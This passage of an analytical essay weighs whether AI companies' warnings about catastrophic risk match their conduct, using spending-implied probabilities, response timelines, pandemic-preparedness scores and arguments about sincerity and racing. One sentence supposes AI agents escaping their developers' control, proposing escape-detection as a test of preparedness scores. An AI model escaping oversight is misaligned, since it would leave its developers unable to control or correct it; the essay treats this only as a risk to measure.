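The choice of which actions to compare with a developer's warnings can decide the result. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed conduct by Anthropic that seems at odds with its warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing, dropping its promise to pause alone, and its draft bill. Amodei answered with his own list, which included supporting SB 53, strictly filtering biology questions, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that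 Anthropic gave something up by taking those actions but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Both lists can be accurate and still support different conclusions, because each man chose his items after the events. A fair checklist therefore has to be based on what the speaker said beforehand.

A checklist that compares what people call necessary with what they do also favors those who call nothing necessary. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risk, so Mistral would have almost no gap between stated concern and action, although it got the lowest grade in the index. Ghaffary reports that President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", so his gap is small too.

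#### The probability implied by spending

Economists often infer what people believe from what they will pay for. Suppose a precaution costs *C* a year and would remove a fraction *r* of the yearly chance of a disaster, *p*, that would cause a loss of *L*. The precaution is worth buying if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

An institution that refuses it therefore acts as if *p* were below *C*/(*rL*), while one that buys it acts as if *p* were above that, unless it had another reason to buy.

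Take a company that refuses to spend another $1 billion a year on safety. If the money would have removed a tenth of the risk, and the company counts only the loss of its own value of $1 trillion, it acts as if the yearly chance of disaster were below

1 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 1%.

Both assumptions are disputable, but the table shows the same refusal under different ones. Its last row values eight billion lives at $1 million each.

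| Loss counted | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (the company) | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $100 trillion (roughly a year of world output) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| $8,000 trillion (everyone's lives) | 0.00125% | 0.000125% | 0.000025% |

The probability implied by a single refusal to spend money depends on assumptions such as how much of the risk the money would remove and whose losses count. It can be anywhere from below 10% to below 0.000025%, a 400,000-fold range. Someone who shared Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year could almost defend the refusal if the money removed a tenth of the risk and only the company's own loss counted. If everyone's lives counted, that person would be acting as if the risk were about 8,000 times smaller than their estimate.

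The size of the loss assigned to a catastrophe is partly a moral choice. How much of the risk safety spending would remove is a factual question, but few people could answer it. Reuters reports that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety investments are unclear. If nobody knows whether another billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk or half of it, a low probability of catastrophe inferred from spending may reflect doubt that the spending would work.

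This method works better for following one institution over time, though it can't establish what anyone believes. If a company refused a precaution last year and pays for it this year, while the precaution's cost and likely effect haven't changed, either the company's estimate of the danger has risen or it now has another reason to pay. These explanations are hard to separate in the case of OpenAI's monitoring, because after the Hugging Face breach the company also had lawsuits and customers to think about.

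#### The time from statement to measure

The simplest method is to count how long an institution takes to act after it voices concern.

| Statement | Measure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Anthropic's first framework | 16 weeks |
| | OpenAI's first framework | 29 weeks |
| | Google DeepMind's first framework | 50 weeks |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | American federal law on frontier AI | At least three years |
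| Labour manifesto, June 2024 | British frontier AI bill | At least 27 months |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | METR's researchers inside Anthropic | Three to seven weeks |

Dates are easy to check and don't depend on anyone's estimate of the danger. But a measure may have been in preparation long before the statement, and one adopted quickly can still be bad. The American row also pairs a declaration made under one president with a legislature that now deals with a different president, who never signed the declaration.

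Estimates of how long institutions take to act must include incomplete measures. The three frameworks took about 32 weeks on average, but averaging only completed measures leaves out the two laws that haven't been enacted and makes it seem that institutions act within months.

### Whether preparedness scores predict performance

All three methods assume that recorded action makes people safer. Pandemics allow a rare test of that assumption, because experts scored countries' preparedness shortly before one began.

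The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security with the Economist Intelligence Unit, rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th. Covid-19 then killed very large numbers of Americans and Britons, while New Zealand kept deaths very low for two years. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey et al., 2020) found that the index did not predict the pandemic responses of the OECD's mostly rich members.

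But raw death counts are an unfair test. Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. If the disease killed 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else, a country where 20% of those infected were over 65 would lose

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 1.08%

of them. A country where the old made up only 4% would lose about 0.3%, even if both responded equally well. Countries with weak health systems also missed many deaths, which made them look better.

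Later researchers corrected for this and disagreed about the result. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, or deaths among the infected, after adjusting for age and other factors. Countries with more trust in government and in other people had fewer infections. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2023) instead compared excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number, adjusted for age. It found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, with the United States a striking exception. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, which doesn't refute their analysis but is a reason to want an independent check.

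The scores probably reflected real capacity but were a poor guide to whether leaders would use it. The American case is a reason not to rely on a high rank. An AI preparedness score is harder to correct, because researchers can't compare it with deaths from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They could test it against smaller events, for example by checking whether companies with better scores detect escaped agents sooner, but a few incidents would provide only weak evidence.

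### From a gap to insincerity

Some critics go from the gap to a conclusion about character. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The institution says that the danger is grave.
2. It does little about the danger.
3. An institution that believed this would do much more.
4. So it doesn't believe what it says.

Each premise needs more support than it usually gets. People often support the first by taking one employee's estimate, or a lawyer's conditional sentence, as the view of the whole institution. The second depends on knowing what the institution does, and outsiders may not see its private work. The argument depends most on the third, which is true only if the institution could do more, expected that doing more would help, cared about the losses of others as well as its own, and had no better way to reduce the danger.

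The gap is still evidence. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company is sincere or insincere, and that 60% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would show a gap like this. After seeing it, the observer should put the chance of sincerity at

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

That lowers the figure by ten points, which falls short of proof. If the company then gives up a large contract for safety, as half of sincere companies but only a fifth of insincere ones would, the figure rises to about 63%. So it matters how well other explanations account for the gap.

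Institutional delay explains part of the gap between stated concern and action. Anthropic linked its revenue this year to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so part of its current spending reflects what its leaders believed in 2025. Parliaments act even more slowly. But if delay were the only cause, the gaps would close with time, and the longer Britain goes without its AI bill, the less well delay explains the bill's absence.

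Alternatively, the concern may be exaggerated and the action about right. Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei overstates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He told CBS News that his concerns are genuine and that some of his claims "just can be verified now". If the warnings were only advertising, Anthropic should avoid losing money over them, but it has lost some. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in the Indian Express, reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic also had a costly dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But that refusal is better evidence that the company has principles about war and privacy than that it believes AI may kill everyone.

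Many people at these companies think that taking part in AI development lowers the risk. Anthropic's case against pausing alone rests on this belief, and Boston 25 News reports that the company presents even its share offering as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. Someone who believes this can sincerely fear catastrophe and still spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. But the belief can be used to excuse almost any conduct, and it is convenient for the people who hold it. They could make it testable by naming what would change their minds, such as finding that safety work keeps falling further behind capabilities despite their efforts.

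The best-supported explanation for the gap is a collective-action problem, in which each company would slow down if the others did. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its figures, including how it allocates computing, to shift if the industry coordinated on its pace. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way.

If a company is trapped in a race, it should want rules that bind everyone, because they would remove the penalty for being careful. Outsiders can check this by looking at the company's lobbying, which is better evidence of its sincerity than its spending is. Opposition to one badly drafted bill proves little, but a company that opposes every binding rule can't blame the race for its conduct. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Sam Altman both argued in September that companies would pace AI safely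 on their own, according to Ghaffary. That position is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition leaves a company no choice. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for some binding rules, and they could show that they mean it by backing a specific bill that would slow them down too.
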